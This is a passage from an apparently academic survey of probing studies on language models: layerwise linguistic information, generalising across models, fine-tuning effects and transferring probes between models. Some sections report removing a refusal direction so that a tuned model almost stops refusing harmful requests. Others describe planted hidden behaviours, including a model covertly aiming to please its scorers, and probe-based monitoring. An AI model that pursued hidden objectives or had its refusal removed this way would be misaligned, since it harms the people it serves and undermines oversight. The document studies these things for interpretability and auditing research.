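Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed each layer separately and reported compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model, divided by the description length. For example, they had 203,919 grammatical links, each with one of 49 labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 49, or about 5.6, bits to send, so all of them take roughly 1.1 million bits. With the activations from BERT's layer 8, the description length was about 75,000 bits, so the compression was 15.25.

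The table shows compression for grammatical links at some of the layers.

| Layer | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 5.01 | 6.35 |
| 4 | 12.75 | 13.98 | 11.75 |
| 6 | 14.45 | 14.13 | 14.42 |
| 8 | 15.25 | 13.30 | 16.15 |
| 10 | 13.17 | 11.63 | 15.76 |
| 12 | 11.06 | 7.26 | 13.62 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet concentrates linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. The size of this difference depends on the summary measure. The best layer is 6 for XLNet and 8 for both BERT and ELECTRA, so by this measure ELECTRA's knowledge is no deeper than BERT's. The centre of gravity of compression across all 13 layers is 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.7 for ELECTRA. These values are close partly because every layer allows some compression, which pulls the average towards the middle of the network. The models differ most clearly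 at the end of the network, where XLNet keeps about half of its best compression, BERT 73 percent and ELECTRA 84 percent.

The choice of measure also affects which model looks better overall. XLNet had higher F1 scores than BERT on coreference (91.3 against 91.2) and on classifying relations (82.1 against 80.6), but BERT had higher compression on both. The F1 scores come from a mixture of layers and the compression figures from the best single layer, so the rankings differ in the layers used as well as the measure.

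Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training objective explains the differences in depth. BERT and XLNet have to recover specific tokens at the top of the network, which may displace other information, while ELECTRA has to classify whether each token fits its context. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the table. But XLNet also uses a modified transformer design, and the comparison included only one checkpoint of each model. A change of seed moved previous-token heads by a layer in Trott's small Pythia models, so a difference of a few tenths of a layer between BERT and ELECTRA should be confirmed across several seeds before anyone tries to explain it.

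These results also don't directly contradict the pipeline claim, which concerns the order of properties within a network. Every property could appear at a lower layer in one model than in another without the order changing, so researchers have to compare properties within each model to test the claim. In XLNet, for instance, compression peaked at layer 4 for named entities and at layer 6 for grammatical links, whereas parsing comes before named-entity recognition in the classical pipeline. But compression for grammatical links was only 1 percent lower at layer 4 than at layer 6, a difference too small to establish either order.

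### The pipeline in newer models

*Echoes of BERT* (2025) repeated the test on 25 models from ten families, ranging from BERT's base version to Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. It reported that the hierarchy persists in modern models. This extends the claim well beyond BERT, though the 25 models represent at most ten training recipes.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026), the version of the study published a year later, focuses on two properties in six languages. Lexical identity is which dictionary word a token belongs to ("walk" for "walked"), and inflection is its grammatical form, such as past tense. Lexical identity was easiest to extract in early layers and weakened with depth, while inflection remained linearly decodable throughout.

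The result for inflection does not fit neatly with the idea of a pipeline. If every layer contains a property, its centre of gravity will be near the middle, but this does not show at which stage the network computes it. A property that emerges later could have a similar centre because, for example, it appears only in the middle layers. The scores for each layer would distinguish these cases.

Li and Subramani also found that some models compress their middle-layer activations into few dimensions. Steering was less effective in those layers, although probe accuracy stayed high. A conclusion about what a probe can read could therefore generalise from one model to another even if the same intervention would not work in both.

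Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, looked for a broader ordering in four instruction-tuned models. Using 215 prompts from 16 task categories, Bouwens trained 128 probes to identify a prompt's category from activations at different layers. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable at earlier layers than others in all four models. The models differed more in their late layers, where probe accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B.

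This evidence is preliminary because there are only about 13 prompts per category. Even if all 215 prompts had been used for testing, a score of 80 percent would have a standard error of 2.7 points. The order could also come from vocabulary, since a spatial navigation prompt may contain words like "north" and "left" that a probe can detect in early layers. All four models would then agree because they received the same prompts. A classifier that used only the wording, like Garg's, could test this.

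### Size, architecture and instruction tuning in Holmes

The largest survey of this kind is *Holmes*, a benchmark by Waldis and colleagues (2024). They reviewed more than 270 probing studies and assembled over 200 datasets on morphology (the forms of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. They then probed more than 50 language models. Probing let them test a model's linguistic knowledge separately from its ability to follow instructions in a prompt.

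Larger models generally scored higher. According to the website of the Holmes benchmark, the trend appears above 500 million parameters in Pythia and above 1 billion in T5, a family of Google models. It is strongest for morphology and syntax and weaker for semantics, reasoning and discourse.

A trend within one family is better evidence about the effect of size than the same trend across all 50 models would be. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so differences in data cannot explain why the larger ones scored higher. Across families, larger models also tend to be newer and to have trained on more text. However, the Pythia models with ten seeds per size have at most 410 million parameters, just below the size at which the trend begins, so they cannot show how much scores vary between seeds at the sizes where the trend appears.

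Architecture also mattered. Waldis and colleagues found that decoders (left-to-right models such as GPT-2) encoded properties of individual words less strongly than encoders (models such as BERT, which use context from both sides). On part-of-speech tagging for the 20 most common tokens, even decoders with 70 billion parameters were less accurate than encoders.

This result is more convincing than most comparisons between released models. The decoders were much larger, which should have favoured them because size generally helps. There is also an architectural reason for the gap, since a decoder of any size cannot use the words that come next. The finding therefore probably applies to other decoders when the probe reads the activation at the word itself. A probe that also read the next token's activation might find the missing information.

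Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable responses, had mixed effects. Waldis and colleagues found that it mattered particularly for morphology and syntax. Comparing a tuned model with the model it came from can be better controlled than comparing architectures, because the two models share an architecture and most of their training. But the tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so adding it to a survey provides little new evidence about how well other training procedures produce the same representation.

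A single ranking of models by "linguistic competence" also depends on how many datasets represent each type of knowledge. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) lists 75 tasks on syntax, 67 on semantics, 28 on discourse and 19 each on morphology and reasoning for FlashHolmes, a shorter version of the benchmark. If every task counted equally, syntax and semantics would make up 68 percent of the average and morphology only 9 percent, so a model family that was unusually good at morphology could rank low overall.

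### When architecture, size and date change together

In Holmes, the difference in size worked against the result for encoders. Usually it is impossible to tell which result such differences favour. One difficult case is *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of where psycholinguistic properties of words are accessible. Its five encoders have 304 to 570 million parameters and its five decoders have 14 to 32 billion, so every decoder is at least 24 times as large as every encoder. The decoders' activations are also wider, with 2,880 to 5,376 dimensions against 1,024.

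Suppose the encoders in such a survey averaged 80 on a probe and the decoders averaged 86, and a typical decoder was 60 times as large as a typical encoder. A researcher might model the gap as

6 = c + b × log₁₀ 60

where c is the effect of being a decoder and b is the effect of a tenfold increase in size. Since log₁₀ 60 is about 1.8, the gap fits c = 6 and b = 0, so that the design explains everything. It fits c = −3 and b = 5 equally well, in which case the decoder design lowers the score and size more than makes up for it. Size varies only about twofold within each group, so the models within a group say little about b. More decoders of the same size would not help, but a small decoder or a large encoder would.

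Differences between families can also line up with a design choice by chance. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* followed six models from four families through training and measured how closely the main directions of transformation in neighbouring layers aligned. This alignment is a property of the weights and is measured without a probe. Pythia and BLOOM kept it, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama gradually lost it. The study attributes the difference to architecture. Pythia and BLOOM use the GELU activation function, and the other two use a newer one, SwiGLU.

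The activation function may well be the cause, but the split between families is weak evidence for it. There are three ways to divide four families into two pairs, so any unrelated characteristic that divides them into pairs has a one in three chance of matching the result. Model families differ in so many ways that several of these characteristics will probably match. Training two versions of one model that differ only in the activation function would be much stronger evidence than finding two more families that fit the pattern.

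### Counting families as well as models

Models in one family share most of their design and training, so a survey of 25 models that includes several from the same family is not 25 independent tests. Suppose researchers choose one model from each of six families, A to F, and test whether syntax is easiest to extract in the middle layers. They find that it is for A, B and C but not for D, E and F. They then add five more sizes from one of these families, and all five give the same result as the first model from that family.

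| Models in the survey | Models with the pattern | Families with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One from each family | 3 of 6 (50 percent) | 3 of 6 |
| The same six, plus five more sizes of A | 8 of 11 (73 percent) | 3 of 6 |
| The same six, plus five more sizes of F | 3 of 11 (27 percent) | 3 of 6 |

The proportion of models with the pattern depends on which developer released the most sizes. The extra models in family A show that its result does not depend on size, but they add no evidence about how many families share the pattern.

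Real families are rarely so uniform. A common approximation for the effective number of independent observations in groups of m is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of models and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Twenty models in four families of five, with a within-family correlation of 0.8, are worth 20/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about five independent models. This assumes that the families are independent of one another.

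Released models are often not independent. Different developers train on overlapping collections of web text and reuse code. Some train a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, its teacher, and the new model may then share other tendencies of the teacher. Some start from the same weights. Two of the encoders in *Where meaning lives*, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, come from different organisations, but both began as versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from Facebook. If such links gave all 20 models a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the formula with m = 20 would make them equivalent to about three independent models. At this correlation, adding more models could never raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

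Researchers seldom know ρ, and many developers do not disclose their training data, so nobody can calculate the right number for a real survey. A simple precaution is to report results by family before breaking them down by model. Another is to leave out one family at a time and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Which models get released

Even independent model families would not be a random sample of possible models. Trott compares this with cognitive science, which has long generalised about people from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. Cognitive scientists at least have a defined population and can recruit different people from it.

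The selection may make models look more alike than they would otherwise. Trott cites a hypothesis by Huh and colleagues (2024) that larger models trained on more data represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If so, a survey of successful models will find more agreement than one that also includes weak models and failed runs. Developers have little reason to release a run like the two PolyPythias outliers as their main model. The selection matters less to someone who only wants to know about models good enough to be released, provided future releases resemble current ones.

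Trott argues that these difficulties don't make generalisation less important to study. Researchers can already use open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and they don't need every kind of variation for every question. For instance, a study of where a property is located needs several models but not checkpoints from throughout training. Trott also calls for more open models with controlled training, which would probably require cooperation between institutions.

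Researchers could also stop generalising and probe each new model. Probes take little compute, so this is often the best option for someone who needs to know about one particular model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models similar to make sense of the results. Probing also requires access to a model's activations, which rules out models that companies offer only through an online service.

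### Counterexamples and agreement

Refuting a universal claim doesn't require a representative sample. If someone claimed that every 12-layer transformer encodes grammatical links best in layer 8, XLNet's scores would count against it, however unusual XLNet might be. But the counterexample has to be sound, and the large weight on XLNet's layer 0, which made XLNet look like an exception, may have been due only to the short vectors in that layer.

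Agreement is most informative when the models have little in common. Holmes found that scores rise with size in both Pythia and T5, once models pass a certain size that differs between the two families. Pythia uses a decoder to predict the next token, while T5 uses an encoder and a decoder to fill in missing pieces of text, and the two families were trained on different data. The trend therefore can't depend on any detail that only one family has, which testing more sizes of Pythia alone could not have shown.

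The same reasoning gives the pipeline claim some support. Researchers found a similar broad ordering in recurrent networks in 2018, in BERT in 2019 and in newer transformers in 2025, although they disagreed about how sharply the stages separate. An ordering that recurs in such different networks probably doesn't depend on BERT's masked-word training or attention pattern. It could still depend on something the studies share, such as how the probing tasks differ in difficulty. Untrained LSTMs also had higher part-of-speech accuracy in their first layer than in their second, so part of the ordering may arise without training. Running the full set of pipeline tasks on an untrained copy of each model would show how much of the agreement comes from what the models learned.

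## Probing before and after further training

Before releasing a pretrained language model for general use, developers usually train it further on a particular task, on requests with suitable responses, or with rewards for good answers. This training starts from the pretrained weights, so researchers can probe the model before and after it to check which conclusions still hold. Training a new probe on the changed model tests whether a property is still decodable. Reusing the old probe is a stricter test because the model must also encode the property in the same way.

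Model organisms are models that researchers train to show a known behaviour so that they can test methods for detecting it. A method that detects a deliberately trained behaviour might not detect one that arose in ordinary training.

### Where linguistic information goes

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six language-understanding tasks, with the same settings and three runs. They then trained linear probes at every layer for part of speech, semantic tags and chunks (short phrases such as "the red ball").

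In BERT, probe accuracy stayed at its original level up to layer 9 of 12 for most tasks, then fell by varying amounts. In RoBERTa and XLNet, it began to fall as early as layer 5, and the largest losses in the upper layers exceeded 35 percent for RoBERTa and 70 percent for XLNet.

Most of the information was still somewhere in the network. Durrani and colleagues ranked each model's neurons (the individual numbers in its activations) by how much a part-of-speech probe relied on them, then trained probes on only the top or bottom 5 percent.

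| Part-of-speech accuracy | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top neurons, before fine-tuning | 96.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Top neurons, worst result after fine-tuning | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.7 |
| Bottom neurons, before fine-tuning | 94.9 | 95.3 | 91.2 |
| Bottom neurons, worst result after fine-tuning | 93.9 | 60.4 | 10.3 |

RoBERTa therefore still encodes part of speech after all six kinds of fine-tuning, but its upper layers do not in every case. Before fine-tuning, even the least useful neurons held enough information to tag most words. This remained true of BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning, though accuracy using these neurons fell further in RoBERTa than in BERT. In XLNet, it fell below 50 percent after three of the six tasks.

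In 2020, Merchant and colleagues concluded from BERT alone that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers and does not make a model forget linguistic information. The conclusion about the top layers did not extend to RoBERTa or XLNet. Durrani and colleagues describe this as a difference between architectures, but RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT. The difference between those two models must come from their pretraining procedures or from chance, which is possible because the study used only one pretrained checkpoint of each.

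The loss also depended on the task. The models kept linguistic information in their higher layers after training on RTE and two sentence-similarity tasks, but lost more of it after training on sentiment, MNLI and QNLI. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks rely more on linguistic knowledge. However, those tasks each have fewer than 10,000 training examples, while the others each have more than 60,000. If the models trained for the same number of epochs on each dataset, those trained on the larger datasets also received many more weight updates, which could explain the larger losses. Training on equal-sized samples of all six datasets would separate the two explanations.

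Durrani and colleagues also removed six layers from each model and measured accuracy on the tasks themselves. When they removed the bottom six, accuracy on MNLI fell by 5.6 points for BERT, 17.9 for XLNet and 24.8 for RoBERTa. They attribute the differences to BERT also having linguistic information in its upper layers. On QNLI, though, BERT and XLNet both lost 7.4 points, which this explanation doesn't predict. Lower layers also do the first processing of the input, so removing them may reduce accuracy for reasons other than the loss of linguistic information.

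### When a change in score is not a change in knowledge

A higher probe score after fine-tuning may only mean that the information has moved into the representation being probed. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, using BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. The fine-tuning tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2).

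Their linear probes read either the vector of a special first token, which the fine-tuning also used, or the average over all tokens. The table gives the change in accuracy at detecting swapped neighbouring words, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Model | CoLA, first token | CoLA, average | SST-2, first token | SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
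| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

For these two fine-tuning tasks, the average change in the lower layers was under 2.5 points on all three of their probing tasks.

After the models were fine-tuned to judge grammar, probes of the first token detected word order better, but most of this gain disappeared when the probes read all the tokens. The fine-tuned models' first-token scores were not significantly better than the pretrained models' scores with averaging. In RoBERTa, the first token's attention in the last three layers became more evenly spread over the sentence. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have gathered existing information from the other tokens into the first.

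The losses after training on SST-2 mostly remained with averaging, so they need another explanation. Mosbach and colleagues also found that training on SST-2 harmed BERT and RoBERTa's ability to predict masked words more than training on CoLA did. They take this as evidence that SST-2 changed the representations more drastically. Training on SST-2 also took more updates. With 32 examples per update, one pass through its 67,000 examples takes about 2,100 updates, while three passes through CoLA's 8,600 take about 800.

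A lower linear probe score doesn't show that the model has lost the information. Suppose one direction in a pretrained model carries z, which is 1 for a normal sentence and −1 for one with swapped words. After fine-tuning, that direction carries z × s instead, and another direction carries s, which is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. If z and s are independent, logistic regression will predict z no better than guessing, but a probe that can multiply the two values would recover z perfectly. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish lost information from information that is no longer linearly readable.

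Fine-tuning can even improve probe performance in some models and reduce it in others. Fine-tuning on CoLA raised the scores of upper-layer first-token probes for detecting swapped clauses by 1.90 points in BERT and 1.84 in RoBERTa, but lowered them by 1.53 in ALBERT. These differences are small enough to need checking with several fine-tuning runs.

### Instruction tuning

Chat models undergo broader further training than a BERT model fine-tuned for a single task. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it. One had only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses. The other, Meta's Instruct version, went through the company's full course of further training.

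Each model's probe was a direction, its average activation for true statements minus its average for false ones. The probe was trained on five datasets and tested on a sixth.

| Test statements | Base | Supervised | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 84.50 | 94.65 |
| Spanish translations | 97.16 | 98.45 | 95.18 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 91.96 | 88.73 |
| Animal classes | 97.20 | 96.01 | 98.75 |
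| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 94.87 | 96.18 |
| General facts | 77.05 | 77.58 | 82.47 |

Probes could decode truth from all three models, and the models' truth directions were very similar. Accuracy was less stable, rising by 13.6 points on cities and falling by 4 on inventors from the base model to the Instruct version. The base model's probe also did well on the Instruct version's city activations, so the gain on cities came from a change in the activations rather than a better probe.

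Every statement followed four labelled examples that showed the model how to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". These examples gave the base model a clear task, which may have made it behave more like the tuned models. The choice of text matters in other comparisons too. According to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at matching depths when they read web text. On prompts designed to test instruction-following, the activations in their later layers were much less alike. A probing dataset made of ordinary text could therefore miss most of what instruction tuning changed.

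Further training changed how the models represent refusal more than how they represent truth. Du and colleagues took the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests at different layers and token positions, and chose the direction that controlled refusal best. Removing it from the Instruct version cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 percent. The same procedure cut them only from 99 to 79 percent in the supervised model, and from 21 to 17 percent in the base model, which seldom refused. A claim that one direction controls refusal would be right about the Instruct version but mostly wrong about the supervised one, although both came from the same base model.

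The base model's refusal direction also had very low cosine similarity with the tuned models' directions. Du and colleagues conclude that further training changes the direction. Part of the difference could come from their selection procedure, which can choose a different layer or token position in each model.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines what happens when a model goes along with a user's opinion, and compares attention heads in the same base and Instruct models. The ten early heads with the strongest effects in the Instruct version had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. This contrast is exaggerated because the heads were chosen for their strength in the Instruct version, and some will have ranked highly because of noise. A line fitted to the early heads' effects in the two models had a slope of 1.33, which suggests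 a more modest increase. The parts of the mechanism studied were present before instruction tuning, and tuning strengthened some of them.

### Reinforcement learning

There is much less evidence about models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to imitate. An appendix to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary run with four such models from the Llama and Qwen families. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, and the AUROC of a safety probe changed by no more than 0.002. In the same run, models trained on another model's outputs had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96.

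The appendix warns that results from these four models can't be generalised to reinforcement learning as a whole, because testing a probe on a model that has barely changed doesn't show whether the probe would still work after larger changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) cites a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning alters only a fraction of a network's parameters. That would make small changes in activations less surprising, but a few altered weights can still have large effects. Longer reinforcement learning, or rewards for something the base model rarely does, might change probe results much more.

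### Why researchers plant behaviours

Fine-tuning can also create the property that researchers want to find. Nobody has a complete list of what a model learned in ordinary training, so when a method finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether it missed something or there was nothing to find. If they trained a behaviour into the model, they can check whether the method finds it. This is the main argument for model organisms. It is strongest for hidden behaviours, because researchers can label some natural behaviours from a model's outputs, for example by checking whether it abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

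Methods for reading activations have succeeded on such models in several studies described in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). In a blind auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), teams used tools including a sparse autoencoder to discover that a model had a hidden objective of pleasing the systems that score its answers. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) used activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words) to recover secret words from models that give clues about them. Minder and colleagues (2026) found that amplifying the average difference in activations between a model and its original version was often enough to reveal what the model had been taught.

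These model organisms came from narrow fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on data concentrated on one behaviour. Such training may leave unusually clear traces. Minder and colleagues found that their methods worked less well when the training data also included unrelated text.

### The same behaviour from seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters by using different methods to train models to show the same three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. Their base models were OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which have about one billion parameters each.

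Six of Szablewski and colleagues' training methods add the behaviour to a finished model. The training data can be example conversations, documents that express the behaviour indirectly (such as news articles and advertisements), or pairs of responses from which the model learns, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), to prefer the one that shows the behaviour. They used each kind of data alone and in an equal mixture with unrelated data.

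The seventh method, integrated training, is meant to be closer to how a behaviour might arise naturally. OLMo's developers published the roughly 378,000 preference pairs from its original training. Szablewski and colleagues changed or added pairs amounting to less than 2.5 percent of that data, then repeated the whole DPO stage.

Szablewski and colleagues made 42 models, one for each combination of three behaviours, two base models and seven methods. They made another 14 by repeating the OLMo cake models with the data in a different order, and five by teaching OLMo about submarines from newly generated data, for a total of 61. They also made 96 distilled models, or students, which started without the behaviour and learned from the responses of a teacher that had it. Teacher and student always had different base models, because a teacher can pass on traits through hidden signals to a student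 with the same base.

A method might find a behaviour more easily because the model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the models for each behaviour showed it at similar rates. On 435 relevant prompts, the behaviour appeared in roughly 30 percent of responses for the cake facts, 12 percent for Italian food and 75 percent for submarines. Almost all the directly trained models were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. *AuditBench*, a 2026 collection of model organisms by Sheshadri and colleagues, had also found differences between training methods, but had not matched how often the models showed the behaviour.

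### How much the training method mattered

Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, steering and two lens methods, but not linear probes. The logit lens converts activations into probabilities for words, and the Jacobian lens also corrects for changes in representation between layers. In the main tests, all four methods used the difference between the activations of a model with the behaviour and those of a reference model without it. For the oracles and steering, a language model had to guess the behaviour from the results without being told what it was.

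The oracle results show how much the outcome depended on training:

| Group of models | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1 percent |
| Integrated training only | 10.8 percent |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3 percent |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9 percent |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7 percent |
| Students of teachers given DPO after their original training | 6.0 percent |
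| Students of teachers with integrated training | 4.8 percent |

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in essentially every comparison. Scores could differ greatly even between models that behaved alike. On the last layer of the OLMo submarine models, the logit lens assigned 3.4 percent of the probability to relevant words after integrated training and 68.7 percent after training on unmixed conversations. Yet the model with integrated training mentioned submarines slightly more often, in 80.5 percent of responses compared with 75.2 percent.

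The logit lens also produced an exception, with the integrated model scoring highest for Italian food. But that score was 2.4 percent, at a middle layer, and Szablewski and colleagues report that no Italian-food result at that layer rose above noise. The score is weak evidence that integrated training can make a behaviour easier to read.

Other changes to the training had less consistent effects. Mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered oracle accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four, so the earlier finding by Minder and colleagues did not hold in general. Models that learned about submarines from newly generated data were generally harder to read with the logit lens and steering, although they showed the same behaviour equally often. Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma changed the ranking of training methods only slightly for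 Italian food but substantially for the cake facts.

Szablewski and colleagues trained each OLMo cake model with three different orders of the training data, and the order usually made little difference to the scores. However, they tested only one behaviour, which their methods generally read poorly. A method that nearly always fails will get similar scores whatever the order. All three runs also started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing the pretraining seed.

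### Why the planted behaviours differed in readability

The reference model may account for part of the effect of integrated training. That training starts before the DPO stage, so comparing the finished model with its starting point also captures everything else the model learned from hundreds of thousands of preference pairs. When Szablewski and colleagues gave the oracles no reference model, the oracles' scores for Italian food were roughly the same for all seven training methods. Some of the variation in readability may therefore reflect how clearly the behaviour stands out from other changes more than how the finished model represents it.

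This doesn't explain the distilled models, which began as clean models and had no DPO stage to hide the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style that leaves its own trace. A student trained on a teacher's ordinary responses would not pick up this trace. They did not test this explanation directly, but if it is correct, earlier successes depended partly on detecting the training data.

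### What this means for linear probes

The scores themselves do not apply to linear probes, because a probe measures something different. Suppose training changes a model's average activations by d = q + r, where q is due to the behaviour and r to everything else. If q has length 1 and r has length 10 and is at right angles to q, the cosine between d and q is 1/√101, or about 0.10. Steering along d will then mostly amplify the other changes.

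A probe can avoid this problem if researchers have labelled examples of responses with and without the behaviour. The change r is present in both groups, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. If the groups are equally large and normally distributed along q, with averages 1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.25 each, a linear probe can classify about 98 percent of responses correctly. A behaviour that oracles and steering miss may therefore still be easy to decode if researchers know which behaviour to look for.

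The warning about generalising from one training method does apply to probes, although artificial data can help them in a different way. A probe trained on a model organism that learned to deceive from stylised conversations might detect the style instead of deception. It could then do well on other models trained on the same data and fail on a model that learned to deceive in ordinary training. All the models are public, so researchers could test whether this happens by training probes to predict whether a response will mention submarines and comparing their accuracy across training methods.

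Every behaviour tested in the 157 models was planted deliberately. Integrated training only approximates how a behaviour would arise without being planted, and it changed just one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but have not tested this. The planted behaviours are also much simpler than deception, and larger models may represent behaviours differently.

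Planted behaviours remain useful because there is often no other way to know what a method should find. If they are usually easier to read than natural ones, failure on them is a good reason to doubt a method, while success is weaker evidence that it will work elsewhere. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models from many training procedures, including distillation, and matching and reporting the frequency of the behaviour. Success across these models would not guarantee success on natural behaviour, but it would show that the method does not depend on any one way of planting behaviour.

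## Applying a probe from one model to another

A probing result can generalise to a second model in two senses. In the weaker sense, a new probe trained on the second model's activations also finds the property. Most comparisons of seeds, training data and architectures test for this. In the stronger sense, the probe trained on the first model also works on the second. People who monitor models with probes would then be able to keep an old probe when the model changes.

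A probe trained on one model fails on a separately trained model unless researchers first align the two models' activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers. The probes did no better than guessing. Probes transferred well when they were trained on activations expressed in coordinates that both models share.

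### Two models with rotated activations

Training optimises a network's outputs, which do not determine the coordinates of its activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix M has no effect on the output if the weights applied to them are multiplied by M⁻¹. The normalisation steps in transformers rule out some of these changes but still allow many rotations, and there is no reason to expect two training runs to arrive at the same one.

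Suppose model A's activation for a statement is (z, u), where z is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and u describes something unrelated, such as the topic. The probe direction w = (1, 0) recovers z. Model B stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (−u, z).

| Statement | Activation in A | Activation in B | Score of w on B | Score of Rw on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 |
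| False | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

On model B, w measures −u and classifies both statements as false. A new probe trained on B would easily succeed, so only the stronger kind of generalisation has failed.

Researchers can repair this without labels by running the same texts through both models. The two pairs of activations in the table determine the rotation R, which has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The rotated direction Rw = (0, 1) recovers z. With real models, researchers use thousands of texts and choose the matrix M that minimises the sum of ‖h_B − Mh_A‖² over those texts. They can let M be any matrix or restrict it to rotations and reflections.

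### Detecting and steering require different maps

A similar repair works whenever h_B = Mh_A for an invertible matrix M. In B, the direction becomes M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of M, because (M⁻ᵀw) · h_B = wᵀM⁻¹h_B = w · h_A. A rotation is its own inverse transpose, which is why Rw worked above. For other maps, the two can differ. Suppose B stores (z + u, u). Then Mw = (1, 0), and its dot product with h_B is z + u, while M⁻ᵀw = (1, −1) gives z.

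Steering vectors follow a different rule because they are changes to an activation. Adding δ to h_A changes h_B by Mδ, so a steering vector is multiplied by M itself.

A map between models of different widths has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit a second map from B back to A and multiply w by that map's transpose. This is equivalent to mapping B's activations into A's space and applying the original probe there. When they moved probes from Llama and Qwen models into Gemma-3-12B this way, the probes kept 86 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the rule for steering vectors, they kept between −10 and 17 percent. A researcher who used the steering rule for probes could have wrongly concluded that the models encode truth and sentiment differently.

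### Two training runs of BERT

The most similar separately trained models differ only in their random seed. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, tested whether an invertible map connects the activations of the 25 MultiBERTs. They expected linear maps to be too simple, so they trained an invertible neural network, BERT-INN. Each of its layers splits an activation into parts a and b, keeps a, and replaces b with b × exp(s(a)) + t(a), where s and t are learned functions. Since a is unchanged, the inverse can recompute s(a) and t(a) and recover b.

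After alignment, the distance between models was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. This suggests that lower layers are more alike across seeds, although part of the rise could come from longer vectors in higher layers. Fine-tuning the models increased the largest distance to about 0.12.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether one model could use another's activations. They fine-tuned pairs of models on the same task, mapped the first model's last-layer activations into the second model's space, and fed them to the second model's classifier. This resembles transferring a probe, except that the second model and its classifier were trained together.

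| Map | MNLI accuracy | SST-2 accuracy | MRPC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random labels) | 33.6 | 50.4 | 52.9 |
| Linear regression | 37.2 | 54.1 | 45.9 |
| Unconstrained neural network | 29.6 | 64.3 | 53.6 |
| BERT-INN | 75.8 | 74.0 | 86.3 |

The unconstrained network fitted the target activations more closely than BERT-INN did (a distance of 0.037 against 0.046 on MNLI texts), but the classifier performed poorly on the network's output. A small average distance evidently doesn't guarantee that the map preserves the information a classifier uses.

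The poor results for linear regression are less informative because the regression may have been badly fitted. Least squares should give the smallest training distance of any linear map, but the paper reports 0.100 for it on MNLI and 0.055 for another linear method. The experiment therefore does not establish that linear maps between seeds fail.

### Base models and their successors

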